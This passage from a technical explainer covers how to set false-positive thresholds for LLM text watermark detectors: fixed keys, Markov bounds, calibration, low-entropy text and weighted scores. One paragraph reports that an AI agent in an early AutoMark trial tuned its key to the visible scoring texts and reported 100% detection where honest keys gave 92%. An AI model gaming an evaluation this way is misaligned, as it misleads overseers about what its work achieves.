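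Janas and colleagues attribute the excess to the uneven word frequencies of real text and to the use of a single key, which prevents these irregularities from averaging out. Repetition is another possible cause. Their detector keeps duplicate points, so a phrase that recurs in step with the blocks can add several points to the same line. One key per block length isn't enough to separate these explanations. Janas and colleagues recommend the formula for targets of 1% and 0.1% but advise operators to check stricter thresholds on real text.

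### The same green list everywhere

The watermark with the most shared structure is Unigram-Watermark, whose single green list gives "the" the same colour in every sentence anyone writes. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proves a per-text bound for it. With probability at least 1 − α over the random choice of list, the z-score of a fixed text is at most

√(64 V ln(9/α) / (1 − γ)) + 16 C ln(9/α) / √(nγ(1 − γ)),

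where n is the number of tokens, γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, C is the number of times the most frequent token occurs, and V is the sum of the squared token counts divided by n. A detector can calculate V and C from the text itself and raise its threshold for repetitive writing. The paper's extreme case is a football commentator who shouts "Goal goal goal". Either all the tokens are green or none are, so no useful bound is possible.

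The bound is far too loose for ordinary prose. When half the vocabulary is green, no text can score above √n. But if "the" makes up 5% of a text, V is at least 0.0025n, and for α = 1% the first term of the bound alone is at least about 1.5√n, so a detector that used the bound as its threshold would never flag that text.

A fixed green list can have a very high false-positive rate at the usual threshold of z = 4. Suppose two tokens drawn at random from English text match 1% of the time. The green share of ordinary English then varies from list to list with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With nearly one list in five, more than 54.5% of English tokens are green, which is enough for a z-score of 4 in a 2,000-token document. Such a list would flag most human documents of that length, although the bell-curve formula gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 33,000.

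Counting each distinct token once per text, as the paper's alternative detector does, greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each document has 400 distinct tokens and shares 100 of them, mostly common words and punctuation, with a typical other document. The variance of the shift is then 0.25, and about one list in 44 has a false-positive rate above 6% when the target is 1%. The paper's own tests showed no such excess, but they used too few lists to reveal a problem that affects one in 44.

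The paper suggests replacing the green list occasionally to make it harder for outsiders to infer. This would also limit the damage from a bad list, since the false-positive rate over many years would approach the average over keys. However, the detector would have to check every text against all the old lists, making a chance match more likely.

### Markov's inequality as a repair

The average-over-keys guarantee does limit how many bad keys there can be. Suppose the detector runs at a threshold t, so that the mean of F(k) over all keys is at most t. Let B be the share of keys whose rate is above r. These keys alone contribute more than B · r to the mean, unless B is zero, and the other keys cannot contribute less than nothing. Therefore

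B ≤ t / r.

By Markov's inequality, the operator can ensure that at most a share δ of keys has a false-positive rate above r by setting the threshold at t = r · δ. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* calls such a detector PAC-valid, after the term "probably approximately correct" from machine learning theory.

For an overall target of α, the paper splits the allowance equally and sets both r and δ to α/2. The threshold becomes

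t = α² / 4,

and at most α/2 of keys have a rate above α/2. With a target of 1%, the detector flags a text only if its p-value is at most 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a rate above 0.5%. The chance of drawing a bad key and the chance that a good key flags a given text add up to at most 1%.

This argument does not require a sample of human writing. If the detector has a per-text guarantee, the result holds for essays, contracts, code or any other kind of text. But the 0.5% of keys that are bad may differ for each kind. To keep the share of keys that are bad on any of 11 collections below 0.5%, an operator would have to divide the threshold by a further factor of 11, to about 0.00023%.

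Gloaguen and colleagues had suggested the same rule two months earlier. They multiply every p-value by 1/β, where β is the share of keys the operator will allow to exceed the target false-positive rate. With β = 5%, the factor is 20, so a target rate of 1% requires an original p-value of 0.05% or less. This threshold is less strict than 0.0025% because it allows up to 5% of keys to exceed the 1% target.

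They also devised a test for watermarks that lack such a proof. It measures the false-positive rates of many keys, each on a separate set of unmarked texts, and rejects the watermark if more keys have unusually high rates than β and ordinary sampling error can explain. Their configurations of Gumbel-max and SynthID failed, while their configuration of TextSeal passed.

### Why no looser threshold works in general

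*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* also proves that nobody can improve on the threshold r · δ without knowing more about the watermark. For any looser threshold, some detector has an exact per-text guarantee but still has too many bad keys.

For example, let r and δ both be 0.5%, and suppose an operator uses a threshold of 0.004% instead of 0.0025%. Suppose also that 0.6% of keys are bad and give human texts p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.6%, while all other keys give p-values spread evenly between 0.6% and 100%. For any single text, the p-value under a random key is then spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the per-text guarantee requires. Yet each bad key flags 0.004/0.6, or about 0.67%, of human texts. Both that rate and the 0.6% share of bad keys are above 0.5%.

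Real watermarks are unlikely to behave like this. In the earlier example, where two texts share 20 of their 1,000 pairs, a threshold of about 0.18% would keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.5% for all but 0.5% of keys. The general rule is about 70 times stricter because it has to cover every possible pattern of bad keys. An operator who could prove how much the rates vary between keys could safely use a looser threshold, but the proof would require assumptions about how people write.

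### What the stricter threshold costs

At the 0.0025% threshold, none of the 1,000 keys for any text watermark in the experiment had a false-positive rate above 1.5% on any collection. To measure how much this threshold reduced detection, the researchers used ten keys per watermark and generated 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens with each key. The table gives the percentage of these watermarked texts that each detector caught.

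| Watermark | Threshold 1% | Threshold 0.0025% |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain (rebuilt) | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Green list | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| TextSeal | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| Gumbel-max | 98.6 | 95.3 |
| SynthID-Base | 97.8 | 93.4 |
| GaussMark | 99.4 | 89.4 |

The rows do not rank the watermarks fairly because the texts came from different models. When the researchers used one larger model for all the watermarks, the loss at 1,000 tokens was small in every case.

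The new threshold reduces detection more for shorter texts. It is 4.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate. Because the expected score of marked text grows with the square root of its length, a text must be about three times as long as before to have an even chance of detection, for example 300 tokens instead of 100.

Detection of edited text also suffers, because editing weakens the signal. In AutoMark's trials, the agents running on GPT-6 Astra chose to multiply all their p-values by 20. When Gloaguen and colleagues replaced this factor with the smallest one that passed their test, the agents' best watermarks caught 13 to 15 percentage points more of the paraphrased texts. That is roughly how much detection is lost by requiring a proof instead of a successful test.

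### When the per-text error is tiny

Markov's inequality costs much less, in relative terms, for detectors that already aim at extremely small errors. If a random key flags any given text with probability at most 10⁻¹², the average rate over keys is also at most 10⁻¹². The share of keys with a rate above 10⁻⁶ is therefore at most

10⁻¹² / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

If the false-positive rate averaged over random keys is 10⁻¹², at most one key in a million flags more than one human text in a million. The operator then has to trust only that their key isn't one of these exceptions. For a score that follows the bell curve, a rate of 10⁻¹² requires a threshold about seven standard deviations above the mean, so texts must be about nine times as long as they would for a 1% false-positive rate.

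If each text has a false-positive probability of at most ε over random keys, then at most a fraction √ε of keys have a false-positive rate above √ε on any given body of writing. Fixing the key therefore makes almost no difference to cryptographic soundness, because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible. All but a negligible fraction of keys have a negligible false-positive rate on that writing. Christ and Gunn's code with 10,000 parity checks had an error below 10⁻⁸⁷, so at most a fraction 10⁻⁴³ of keys have a rate above 10⁻⁴³, which is too small to matter in practice.

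The same calculation guarantees almost nothing for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. The square root of 1% is 10%, so the proof does not rule out one key in ten flagging 10% of human texts, as in the example of the 10% of bad keys.

### Screening keys before use

An operator could also draw several keys, measure each one's false-positive rate on a large sample of human writing, and discard those with high rates. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* recommends that providers either check their own key on the kinds of text they expect or use the stricter threshold. It also recommends that developers publish the range of false-positive rates across many keys and several text collections, and the results for individual keys.

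When screening keys against a target false-positive rate of 1%, a sample of 10,000 human-written texts is enough to tell a key at 1.5% from one at 1%. Lower targets require very large samples. If a key flags none of 300,000 texts, the operator can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 100,000, but only for writing similar to the sample.

How well a key's result on one kind of writing predicts its result on another depends on the context length. With one token of context and a correlation of about 0.34, a key that is one standard deviation better than average on web pages will typically be about a third of a standard deviation better than average on legal texts. With four tokens, a good result on web pages is almost no help in predicting the result on code. Fewer keys are bad with four tokens, but the operator has to look for them separately in each kind of text, especially where people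 copy standard passages.

Screening also weakens the per-text guarantee, because the key is no longer a random draw from all keys. If a share s of keys passes the check, a key that passes flags any particular text with probability at most α/s. Discarding the worst tenth of keys therefore raises a 1% bound to about 1.11%. Picking the best of 100 keys raises it to 100 × 1%, which guarantees nothing, because the chosen key could be whichever of the 100 flags a given text. The chosen key would probably still do better than average on most writing, but the only evidence for that would be the sample.

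Choosing a key because it scores well on a sample can also make that score misleading. In an early version of AutoMark, the agents could see the texts used to score them. One agent searched for the key that worked best on those texts and reported detecting 100% of paraphrased passages. With the worst of five randomly drawn keys, the figure was 92%. Similarly, a key chosen for having the fewest false alarms on one sample will probably produce more on new texts, so the operator needs to measure its false-alarm rate on a second sample that wasn't used to choose it.

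## Thresholds learned from sample texts

An operator who has collected human texts to screen keys can also use them to set the threshold. In this process, called calibration, the detector scores a sample of unmarked texts with the key in use and flags a new text only if it scores higher than nearly all of them. Calibration corrects whatever bias the key has on that kind of writing. It also works for scores whose distribution on unmarked text has no convenient formula, including the most sensitive score for SynthID-Text.

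### SynthID-Text's Bayesian score

The mean score weights all 30 rounds of a tournament equally, although the later rounds carry less of the watermark. By then, the two tokens in a match are often the same, so the key can't affect which token wins. The Bayesian score weights each g-value by the evidence it provides. If the two competitors are the same token with probability C, a g-value of 1 adds ln((3 − C)/2) to the score, and a g-value of 0 adds ln((1 + C)/2), which is negative. In the first round of the fruit example, C is 0.365, so a 1 adds 0.28 and a 0 subtracts 0.38. In a late round with C at 0.98, either value changes the score by only about 0.01.

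The detector sums these amounts over all tokens and rounds, adds a constant for the share of marked texts in its training data, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This number is meant to be the probability that the text is marked, but it depends on that share. The detector can't compute the true C, so it uses estimates learned from marked and unmarked texts. In the notes to its released code, *synthid text*, Google tells operators to train the detector separately for each key, on data that represents what their system will generate.

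Because the weights vary, the total doesn't follow a binomial distribution. Omidi and colleagues derive an approximate threshold by treating the total as normally distributed. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* instead sets the threshold from a sample, so that 1% of human answers to a set of questions score above it. The 1% false-positive rate in its results is therefore chosen, and doesn't show the rate for other kinds of text. Google's developer guide *SynthID* describes a detector with two thresholds, which returns "uncertain" for scores between them.

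### The calibrated p-value

Suppose the detector has scored n sample texts with its key. The calibrated p-value of a new text is

p = (1 + number of sample texts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 7 of 999 sample texts score at least as high as the new text, the p-value is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. The formula is the same as for rescoring a text under fresh keys, but here the key stays fixed and the texts vary.

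The p-value is valid if the sample texts and the tested text are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 texts is equally probable. Independent random draws from one large collection meet this condition, but a thousand sample news articles and a tested Python program do not, because the program always comes last.

The proof takes the key as given. Call a text "extreme" if at most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 texts, including itself, score at least as high as it does. The detector flags the tested text at level α exactly when that text is extreme. Now take the lowest-scoring extreme text. All the other extreme texts score at least as high, so there can be at most α(n + 1) extreme texts in total. Under exchangeability, the tested text is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the detector flags it with probability at most

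α(n + 1) / (n + 1) = α.

This argument holds for whichever key is drawn, and it does not require a pseudorandom function or independent scores. If a key gives ordinary English high scores, the sample texts also score high, and the threshold rises accordingly.

However, the probability α is an average over possible samples. With a small sample, the false-positive rate an operator gets can be well above or below α. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) reports 20 random splits, each with 200 items for calibration and 800 for testing. At a target of 5%, the measured rates ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points here.

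With 10,000 sample texts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the true rate typically falls within 0.1 percentage points of the target. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, an operator can use the 84th-highest sample score as the threshold instead of the 100th-highest.

### Tests on text from the same source

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* tested calibration with the same 1,000 keys as in its experiment on fixed keys. For each key, the researchers used 10,000 web pages from the C4 collection to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, then tested it on 10,000 other C4 pages. The share of keys with a false-positive rate above 1.5% fell from 9.6% to 0.1% for green lists and from 10.4% to 0.2% for Gumbel-max. None of SynthID's keys exceeded 1.5% with the Bayesian score.

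*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a meaning-based watermark for diffusion language models, which fill in a blanked-out text in any order instead of writing from left to right. A neural network converts each stretch of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score measures how well these lists line up with directions set by the key. Nobody has a formula for how the meanings of human texts are distributed, so setting a threshold for a fixed key requires a sample of them. *DenMark* used 10,000 news pages for each 25-token band of text length.

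Across 100 keys tested at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the measured rate averaged 0.61% for the language model LLaDA-8B, and the worst key reached 0.96%. For a second model, Dream, the average was 0.63% and the worst key reached 0.98%.

The averages are below 1% partly because of a correction for multiple comparisons. The detector tries 26 ways of dividing up a text and multiplies the smallest p-value by 26, so that p-value must be about 0.038% or lower to flag the text. With 10,000 sample texts, p-values come in steps of 1/10,001, and the largest one low enough is 3/10,001. The expected false-positive rate is therefore at most 0.78%, even if no two comparisons ever flag the same text. The test drew its sample and its test texts from the same news collection, so it confirms that calibration works when the texts are exchangeable but doesn't show how the detector would treat essays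 or code.

### Thresholds from web pages applied to other writing

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* also applied the C4 thresholds to other collections. The table gives the results, in percent, for SynthID with the Bayesian score. For comparison, it also includes a green list, both with its exact formula and with calibration. The target is 1%.

| Unmarked text | SynthID, average rate | SynthID, bad keys | Green list, bad keys by formula | Green list, bad keys after calibration |
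|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other C4 web pages | 1.12 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Wikipedia | 0.40 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Patents | 1.29 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 |
| Scientific papers | 2.04 | 95.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| Technical chat logs | 7.65 | 100.0 | 11.9 | 23.6 |
| Company emails | 10.69 | 100.0 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| European Parliament | 20.41 | 100.0 | 5.9 | 22.9 |
| Legal texts | 20.76 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Python code | 34.12 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 23.8 |

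On Python code, every SynthID key exceeded the limit, and the detector flagged more than a third of the programs on average. At a target false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged 70%.

For green lists, calibration on web pages increased the error on most of the other collections. Suppose a key shifts scores by a on web pages and by b on code, and that the two shifts have the same variance across keys. Without calibration, the error on code is b. Calibration on web pages subtracts a, leaving b − a, whose variance is 2(1 − ρ) times that of b, where ρ is the correlation between the two shifts. Calibrating on one kind of text therefore helps with another only if ρ is above one half. For green lists, the average correlation between collections was only 0.34.

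Mismatched key biases cannot explain the SynthID results, because they would make some keys worse and others better. Instead, nearly all SynthID keys failed on the same collections and passed on the others. The cause must be some property of the texts that affects every key alike.

One possible explanation is the number of tokens scored. In unmarked text, the g-values are fair coin tosses in both code and prose, but each scored token adds evidence against a watermark and so lowers the expected Bayesian score. Google's released implementation skips repeated contexts, which leaves fewer tokens to score in a repetitive program.

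A simplified score with one round and C = 0.365 shows how large this effect could be. With 1,000 scored tokens, unmarked text averages −53 with a standard deviation of 10.4, so a threshold of about −29 gives a 1% false-positive rate. With 900 scored tokens, the average rises to −48, and 2.8% of unmarked texts exceed the same threshold. With 600, the average is −32, and about 36% exceed the threshold.

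This explanation is a conjecture. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* attributes the failure more generally to a bias that calibration amplifies when a score has no formula. If the number of scored tokens is the main cause, an operator could fix much of the problem by setting a separate threshold for each number. This wouldn't require human texts, because the operator could simulate coin tosses, apply the learned weights to them, and use the score that 1% of the simulated texts exceed as the threshold. This would give a per-text guarantee, as long as the weights weren't trained with the key in use. For SynthID's simpler weighted-mean detector, Google DeepMind already recommends computing thresholds at specific text lengths.

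Google has not published its production detector. The researchers suspect it uses a version of the Bayesian score, because the *Nature* paper concentrates on that score, but they could not confirm this. Google may also use different thresholds for code or return "uncertain" for many of these texts. The 34% error rate therefore applies to a published method with one threshold for all texts, and the rate for Google's own detector could be quite different.

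### Drift over the years

Even a sample from the right source becomes outdated. The researchers took 10,000 web pages per year from 2013 to 2025, calibrated each key on one year and tested it on every later year. For green lists, Gumbel-max and TextSeal, the share of bad keys grew steadily with the number of years between calibration and test data. SynthID's Bayesian score deteriorated fastest. SynthID's mean score and the rebuilt textGrain detector, which both use four tokens of context, hardly changed.

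Some new web pages contain watermarked text, so an operator can't update the sample just by collecting fresh pages every year. Marked texts in the sample raise the threshold, which doesn't cause false alarms but makes the detector miss more marked text. At very low target false-positive rates, a handful of marked pages could make detection almost impossible. Text from before watermarking avoids this problem but becomes less representative every year.

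### Sample sizes for very low thresholds

As with fresh keys, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the detector needs at least 1/α − 1 sample texts to flag anything at level α. With only that many texts, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so a single unusual text can move it a long way. The true false-positive rate is then more than twice the target about 14% of the time. To keep the typical error in this rate to a tenth of the target, the operator needs about 100 times as many texts.

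| Target rate | Fewest sample texts | Texts for a typical error of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100,000 |
| 0.0025% | 39,999 | 4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 100 million |

The 0.0025% in the third row is the threshold the α²/4 rule gives for a 1% target. The operator must rescore the whole sample for every new key, and each separate threshold for a length or kind of text needs a sample of this size. Corrections for multiple comparisons increase the required sample size further. DenMark multiplies its p-values by 26, so with 10,000 texts per length band it cannot report a p-value below 0.26%.

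### The case for calibration

Unlike a formula, calibration accounts for programming errors and weak hash functions, provided they affect the sample and the tested texts alike. It also lets designers use more sensitive scores. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, the calibrated Bayesian score detected 100.0% of 1,000-token texts watermarked with SynthID, compared with 97.8% for the mean score with a formula-based threshold.

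Calibration can also answer questions that the usual formulas don't address. *Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a teacher who lets students correct their grammar with a watermarked model but forbids them to generate content with it. The standard p-value tests whether an essay is free of the watermark, but the teacher needs to know whether the model generated content. In the paper's simulation, a teacher who flagged every essay with a p-value below 5% would wrongly accuse 4% of students who wrote without the model and 25.5% of those who used it only to correct grammar.

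Xie and colleagues propose that the teacher apply the permitted edits to past essays and use the results as the sample. The calibrated p-value gives the share of rule-abiding essays with at least as strong a watermark as the one being tested. They tested this on 8,884 essays by non-native English speakers, with six kinds of permitted editing. With samples of 30 to 200 essays, the average false-positive rate stayed around or below the 5% target. When only grammar correction was allowed, even 30 sample essays were enough to catch nearly all students who had a model expand their essay. But with that few samples, the method caught less than half of the essays edited slightly more than the rules allowed.

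For teachers without many essays on the same assignment, Xie and colleagues suggest pooling several assignments. The method computes the share of essays in each past assignment that score higher than the essay being tested, then averages these shares, with one extra term for the new assignment. It treats the assignments as exchangeable, so a new one must resemble the old ones in difficulty and purpose. With K past assignments, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so a 5% threshold requires at least 19 past assignments, however many essays each contains.

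Thresholds are harder to set for classes that mix native and non-native speakers. A model corrects more in non-native speakers' essays, so the same permitted edit leaves a stronger watermark in them. When Xie and colleagues calibrated mostly on essays by native speakers, the false-positive rate for non-native speakers reached 13.2%. Calibrating only on non-native speakers' essays avoids this, but with 15 essays the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, so a 5% threshold cannot flag anyone.

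One compromise is to keep the whole sample but give more weight to essays whose scores are more typical of non-native speakers. With 30 non-native essays in the sample, this lowered the false-positive rates to between 4.0% and 7.9%, depending on the permitted edit. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the estimates used to set the weights. *Watermarking* (2026) says more generally that weighted calibration restores validity only if the operator knows or can reliably estimate how the tested texts differ from the sample.

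In the simulation, a known model edited each finished essay once, but students in real classrooms may go back to a model many times while writing. Different models also leave watermarks of different strengths, even when given the same instructions.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* recommends against calibrated detectors wherever a false accusation would do serious harm, because nobody can collect a sample that resembles everything people might submit. A detector whose formula is valid for wholly unmarked writing can add calibration as a second check, flagging a text only if both p-values are at most 1%. The false-positive rate on such writing then can't exceed that of either test alone, so a badly chosen sample can't cause extra false alarms. Requiring both tests would reduce detection only slightly on long texts. In the green-list experiment, each test alone caught 99.8% of marked 1,000-token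 texts, so the two together would catch at least 99.6%.

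## Text in which the writer has little choice of words

Calibrated detectors raised many of their false alarms on code and legal texts, where the writer often has little choice about the next word. Such text has low entropy, but low entropy doesn't cause false positives in a detector that uses a formula, because the per-text guarantee depends on the random choice of key, however predictable the text is. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the line `for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]` as an example of low-entropy text. Most programmers who begin this line will finish it the same way, but a random key still makes each distinct pair in it green half the time.

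Low entropy can raise the false-positive rate indirectly. Formulaic text tends to be repetitive, and a threshold learned from web pages may be wrong for code. Low entropy also makes marked text harder to detect, which gives operators a reason to loosen their thresholds.

### How much signal a choice can carry

A green-list watermark can only influence a choice if several tokens are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this with the spike entropy of the model's probabilities pₖ,

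S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ), summed over all tokens k,

where m is a constant that depends on the watermark's settings. S is lowest, at 1/(1 + m), when one token has all the probability, and close to 1 when the probability is spread over a large vocabulary. If the boost multiplies the weight of green tokens by a = e^δ and green lists cover a share γ of the vocabulary, then m = (1 − γ)(a − 1)/(1 + γ(a − 1)). A marked text of T tokens with average spike entropy S has an expected green count of at least

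T · S · γa / (1 + γ(a − 1)).

With γ = ½ and δ = 2, m is 0.76 and the last factor is 0.88. If the next token is certain, S is 0.568 and the bound is exactly 50%, the same as for unmarked text. If two tokens are equally likely, the bound is 64% and the true figure is 69%. If the probability is spread over thousands of tokens, the bound reaches 88%.

The 200-token news passages in the experiment had an average spike entropy of 0.807. The formula gives a lower bound of 142 green tokens, and the passages had 159.5 on average, well above the 129 needed for detection. Every passage the detector missed was in the lowest quarter by spike entropy. In these passages, the model had typically copied human text from memory, almost word for word.

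Gumbel-max sampling has a similar limit, which *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves. A chosen token that had probability 1/n has an expected score of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. A token that was certain to be chosen therefore averages 1, the same as in unmarked text, while a token with probability one half averages 1.5 and one with probability one tenth averages 2.9. If the model chooses at every step between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the average score is 1.26 per token. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, it is only 1.05.

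### Stricter thresholds need longer passages

The table uses these averages to estimate how many tokens a marked text needs for the average Gumbel-max score to reach the threshold. At that length, the detector has a roughly even chance of catching the text. The estimates assume that the model faces the same two-way choice at every token and that no pair repeats.

| Choice at each token | Entropy in bits | Threshold 1% | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 1 in 100,000 |
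|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 27 | 49 | 95 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 94 | 170 | 320 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 | 2,400 | 4,200 | 8,000 |

Consider watermarked answers of 200 tokens, where each token is chosen from two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The detector would catch about 84% of these answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, 60% at 0.1% and 18% at 0.001%. The operator can't make the answers longer or their wording less predictable, so accepting more false positives is the easiest way to advertise a high detection rate.

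A looser threshold hardly helps when the model has almost no choice of words. With 99/1 choices, the detector catches only about 6% of marked 200-token answers, even at a 1% false-positive rate. A positive result is then about six times as likely for marked text as for unmarked text, compared with 84 times for the 90/10 answers at the same false-positive rate. It is therefore much weaker evidence that the text is marked.

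Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, worked out how few tokens the best possible watermark needs. They assume that the tokens are independent draws from one distribution with entropy h, measured in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them). To keep false positives at or below α and misses at or below β, the number of tokens must be of the order

(1/h) · ln(1/h) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β)),

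when h is small and both error rates are below 10%. The formula omits a constant factor, so it shows only how the length grows. With β at 5%, tightening α from 1% to 1 in a million makes the required passage about 2.2 times as long.

Earlier analyses found required lengths proportional to 1/h². Going from 90/10 choices to 99/1 choices multiplies the required length by 34 under 1/h², by about 25 for the Gumbel-max sum in the table, and by only 15 under the new formula. Schemes that need less text are therefore possible in principle. But for detectors that know neither the model nor the prompt, the proof shows only that such schemes exist, and real tokens are not independent draws from one distribution.

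Huang, Zhu and colleagues also show how temperature affects the number of tokens needed for detection, using a benchmark with a small Llama 2 model and a false-positive limit of 2%. Gumbel-max needed 93 tokens on average at temperature 1, 190 at 0.7 and 890 at 0.3. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most likely token, so a watermark that preserves the model's output has no randomness to use. A green list needed 136 tokens at temperature 1 but only 65 at temperature 0, because its boost can change which token is most likely. It can therefore mark otherwise fully determined text, but only by changing what the model writes.

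### Weights that depend only on the text

If 20 tokens in a 100-token passage were free choices and 80 were nearly certain, the 80 mostly add noise. Lattimore proposed that detectors give such tokens less weight, using a small helper model to estimate how free each choice was.

For a green list, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, add up the weights of the green tokens instead of counting them. If token i has weight wᵢ and G is the total weight of the green tokens, the score is

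z = (G − γ Σwᵢ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σwᵢ²).

These weights depend on the text and not on the key, so the false-positive guarantee still holds. The key colours each distinct pair independently, as before, and token i adds wᵢ with probability γ and 0 otherwise, which gives the mean and variance in the formula.

A detector that weights tokens differently must recompute the null distribution for each text's weights. Suppose 20 tokens have weight 1, 80 have weight 0.1, and half the vocabulary is green. If the detector scaled these weights to an average of 1 but kept the standard deviation for 100 equally weighted tokens, a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 8% of unwatermarked texts with these weights. The score depends mostly on the 20 heavily weighted tokens, so it varies more than that standard deviation implies.

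Lu and colleagues compare three detectors on simulated low-entropy text of 200 tokens, at a threshold of z = 2, where the bell curve gives a false-positive rate of 2.28%. They calculate that an ordinary green count misses 84.1% of marked texts. SWEET, an earlier method that ignores tokens below an entropy cut-off, misses 41.7%, and a detector with continuous weights misses 33.4%. These figures use the lower bound on the green share, so the true miss rates should be lower for all three.

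The equal false-positive rates are also approximate. SWEET's cut-off leaves 24 of the 200 tokens, and at least 17 of them must be green for z to exceed 2. The exact binomial probability of this is 3.2%, not the 2.28% the bell curve gives. Discarding or down-weighting tokens makes the bell-curve approximation less accurate, even in a long text.

Ignoring low-entropy tokens doesn't always improve detection. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* looked for entropy cut-offs that improved detection by more than 5% on at least half of 100 Dickens texts. For most watermarks, such a cut-off existed in only 30–40% of configurations, and the gain never exceeded 20%. Every cut-off made detection worse for WaterMax, which picks whole sentences by their score and so doesn't concentrate its signal in high-entropy tokens. An operator who tried several cut-offs on a text and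 kept the one with the highest score would invalidate the false-positive guarantee, because the choice would depend on the key.

### Weights that depend on the key

Weighting tokens by entropy can discount strong evidence of a watermark. If a model almost always writes a particular red token but the text has an unlikely green one instead, the watermark probably caused the change. *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that tests for even numbers with `n % 2 < 1` instead of the usual `n % 2 == 0`. An entropy-weighted detector gives this position almost no weight because the usual token was highly predictable.

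This detector adds δ for each green token and subtracts ln(1 + (e^δ − 1)g) for every token, green or red, where g is the total probability of the green tokens according to a helper model. With δ = 2, a green token scores nearly 2 if almost all the probability was on red tokens, but close to 0 if almost all of it was on green ones. On maths problems, this scoring raised the detection rate from below 60% to over 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

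The quantity g depends on both the text and the key, so the simple formula for fixed weights does not apply. Huang, Su and colleagues prove that their detector is the most sensitive at any given false-positive rate, but they define that rate for text drawn from the unwatermarked model. If a person uses more unexpected words than the model does, more of the scores fall near +2 and −2. The total then varies more, so a threshold derived from the model's own text may be too low.

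An operator can still get a valid p-value with the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues, by scoring the text under fresh keys and recomputing g each time.

Weights that seem to depend only on the text could also depend on the key through the helper model. Sander and colleagues trained a small model on watermarked reasoning traces and found that its predictions favoured tokens with high keyed values. If a helper model's training data contained text marked with the key in use, its entropy estimates might depend slightly on that key. The effect on false positives may be tiny, but an operator can rule it out by using a helper model trained before the key was drawn.

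### TextSeal's check on a million passages

TextSeal's detector gives token i the weight

wᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 · (Hᵢ − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin),

where Hᵢ is the entropy that a helper model estimates at that position, and Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest estimates in the text. It multiplies each Gumbel-max score by its weight and adds up the results. Because the detector doesn't know which of TextSeal's two keys produced a token, it first combines the scores under both keys.

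The weighted sum no longer follows the simple Gamma distribution. An exact formula exists, but it becomes numerically unstable when several weights are nearly equal. Sander and colleagues therefore approximate the sum with a Gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance, which accounts for the skew better than a bell curve does.

They checked the false-positive rate on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, with three tokens of context. The unweighted detector's rate closely matched the stated rate down to about 1 in 10,000, where the formula predicts about 100 false positives in a million passages. The weighted detector, with a helper model of 0.8 billion parameters, also stayed within its stated rates. The check supports both formulas for encyclopaedia prose at ordinary thresholds. It is weaker evidence for code or legal boilerplate, where more tokens would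 have low weights, and provides almost no evidence about rates near 1 in a million.

The Gamma approximation is less accurate at very strict thresholds. In the example with 20 tokens of weight 1 and 80 of weight 0.1, using a single key, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate gives a true rate of about 1.15%, and one set for 1 in 100,000 gives about 2 in 100,000. The tail of the true distribution depends mainly on the tokens with the largest weight, and a Gamma curve that matches only the mean and variance falls off too quickly there.

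In return, weighting strengthens detection considerably. In one comparison, the median p-value of marked answers was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ without weights, 6 × 10⁻⁷ with a compressed version of the small helper model, and 6 × 10⁻⁹ with the original 27-billion-parameter model as helper. An operator could use some of this gain to set a stricter threshold instead of raising the detection rate.

### TextOrca's conservative p-value

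A conservative p-value is never smaller than the true one, so it can cause missed detections but no extra false alarms. In December 2026, Mistral released TextOrca, a detector that uses a closed-form expression to calculate such a p-value for a weighted sum of exponential scores. It bins tokens by probability to set the weights and needs no sample of human texts.

The general idea is easy to demonstrate with a standard inequality, though it is not necessarily the one Mistral uses. For a weighted sum S of independent exponential scores with mean 1, and any s between 0 and 1 divided by the largest weight,

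P(S ≥ x) ≤ e^(−sx) / ∏(1 − s·wᵢ), with the product over all scored tokens.

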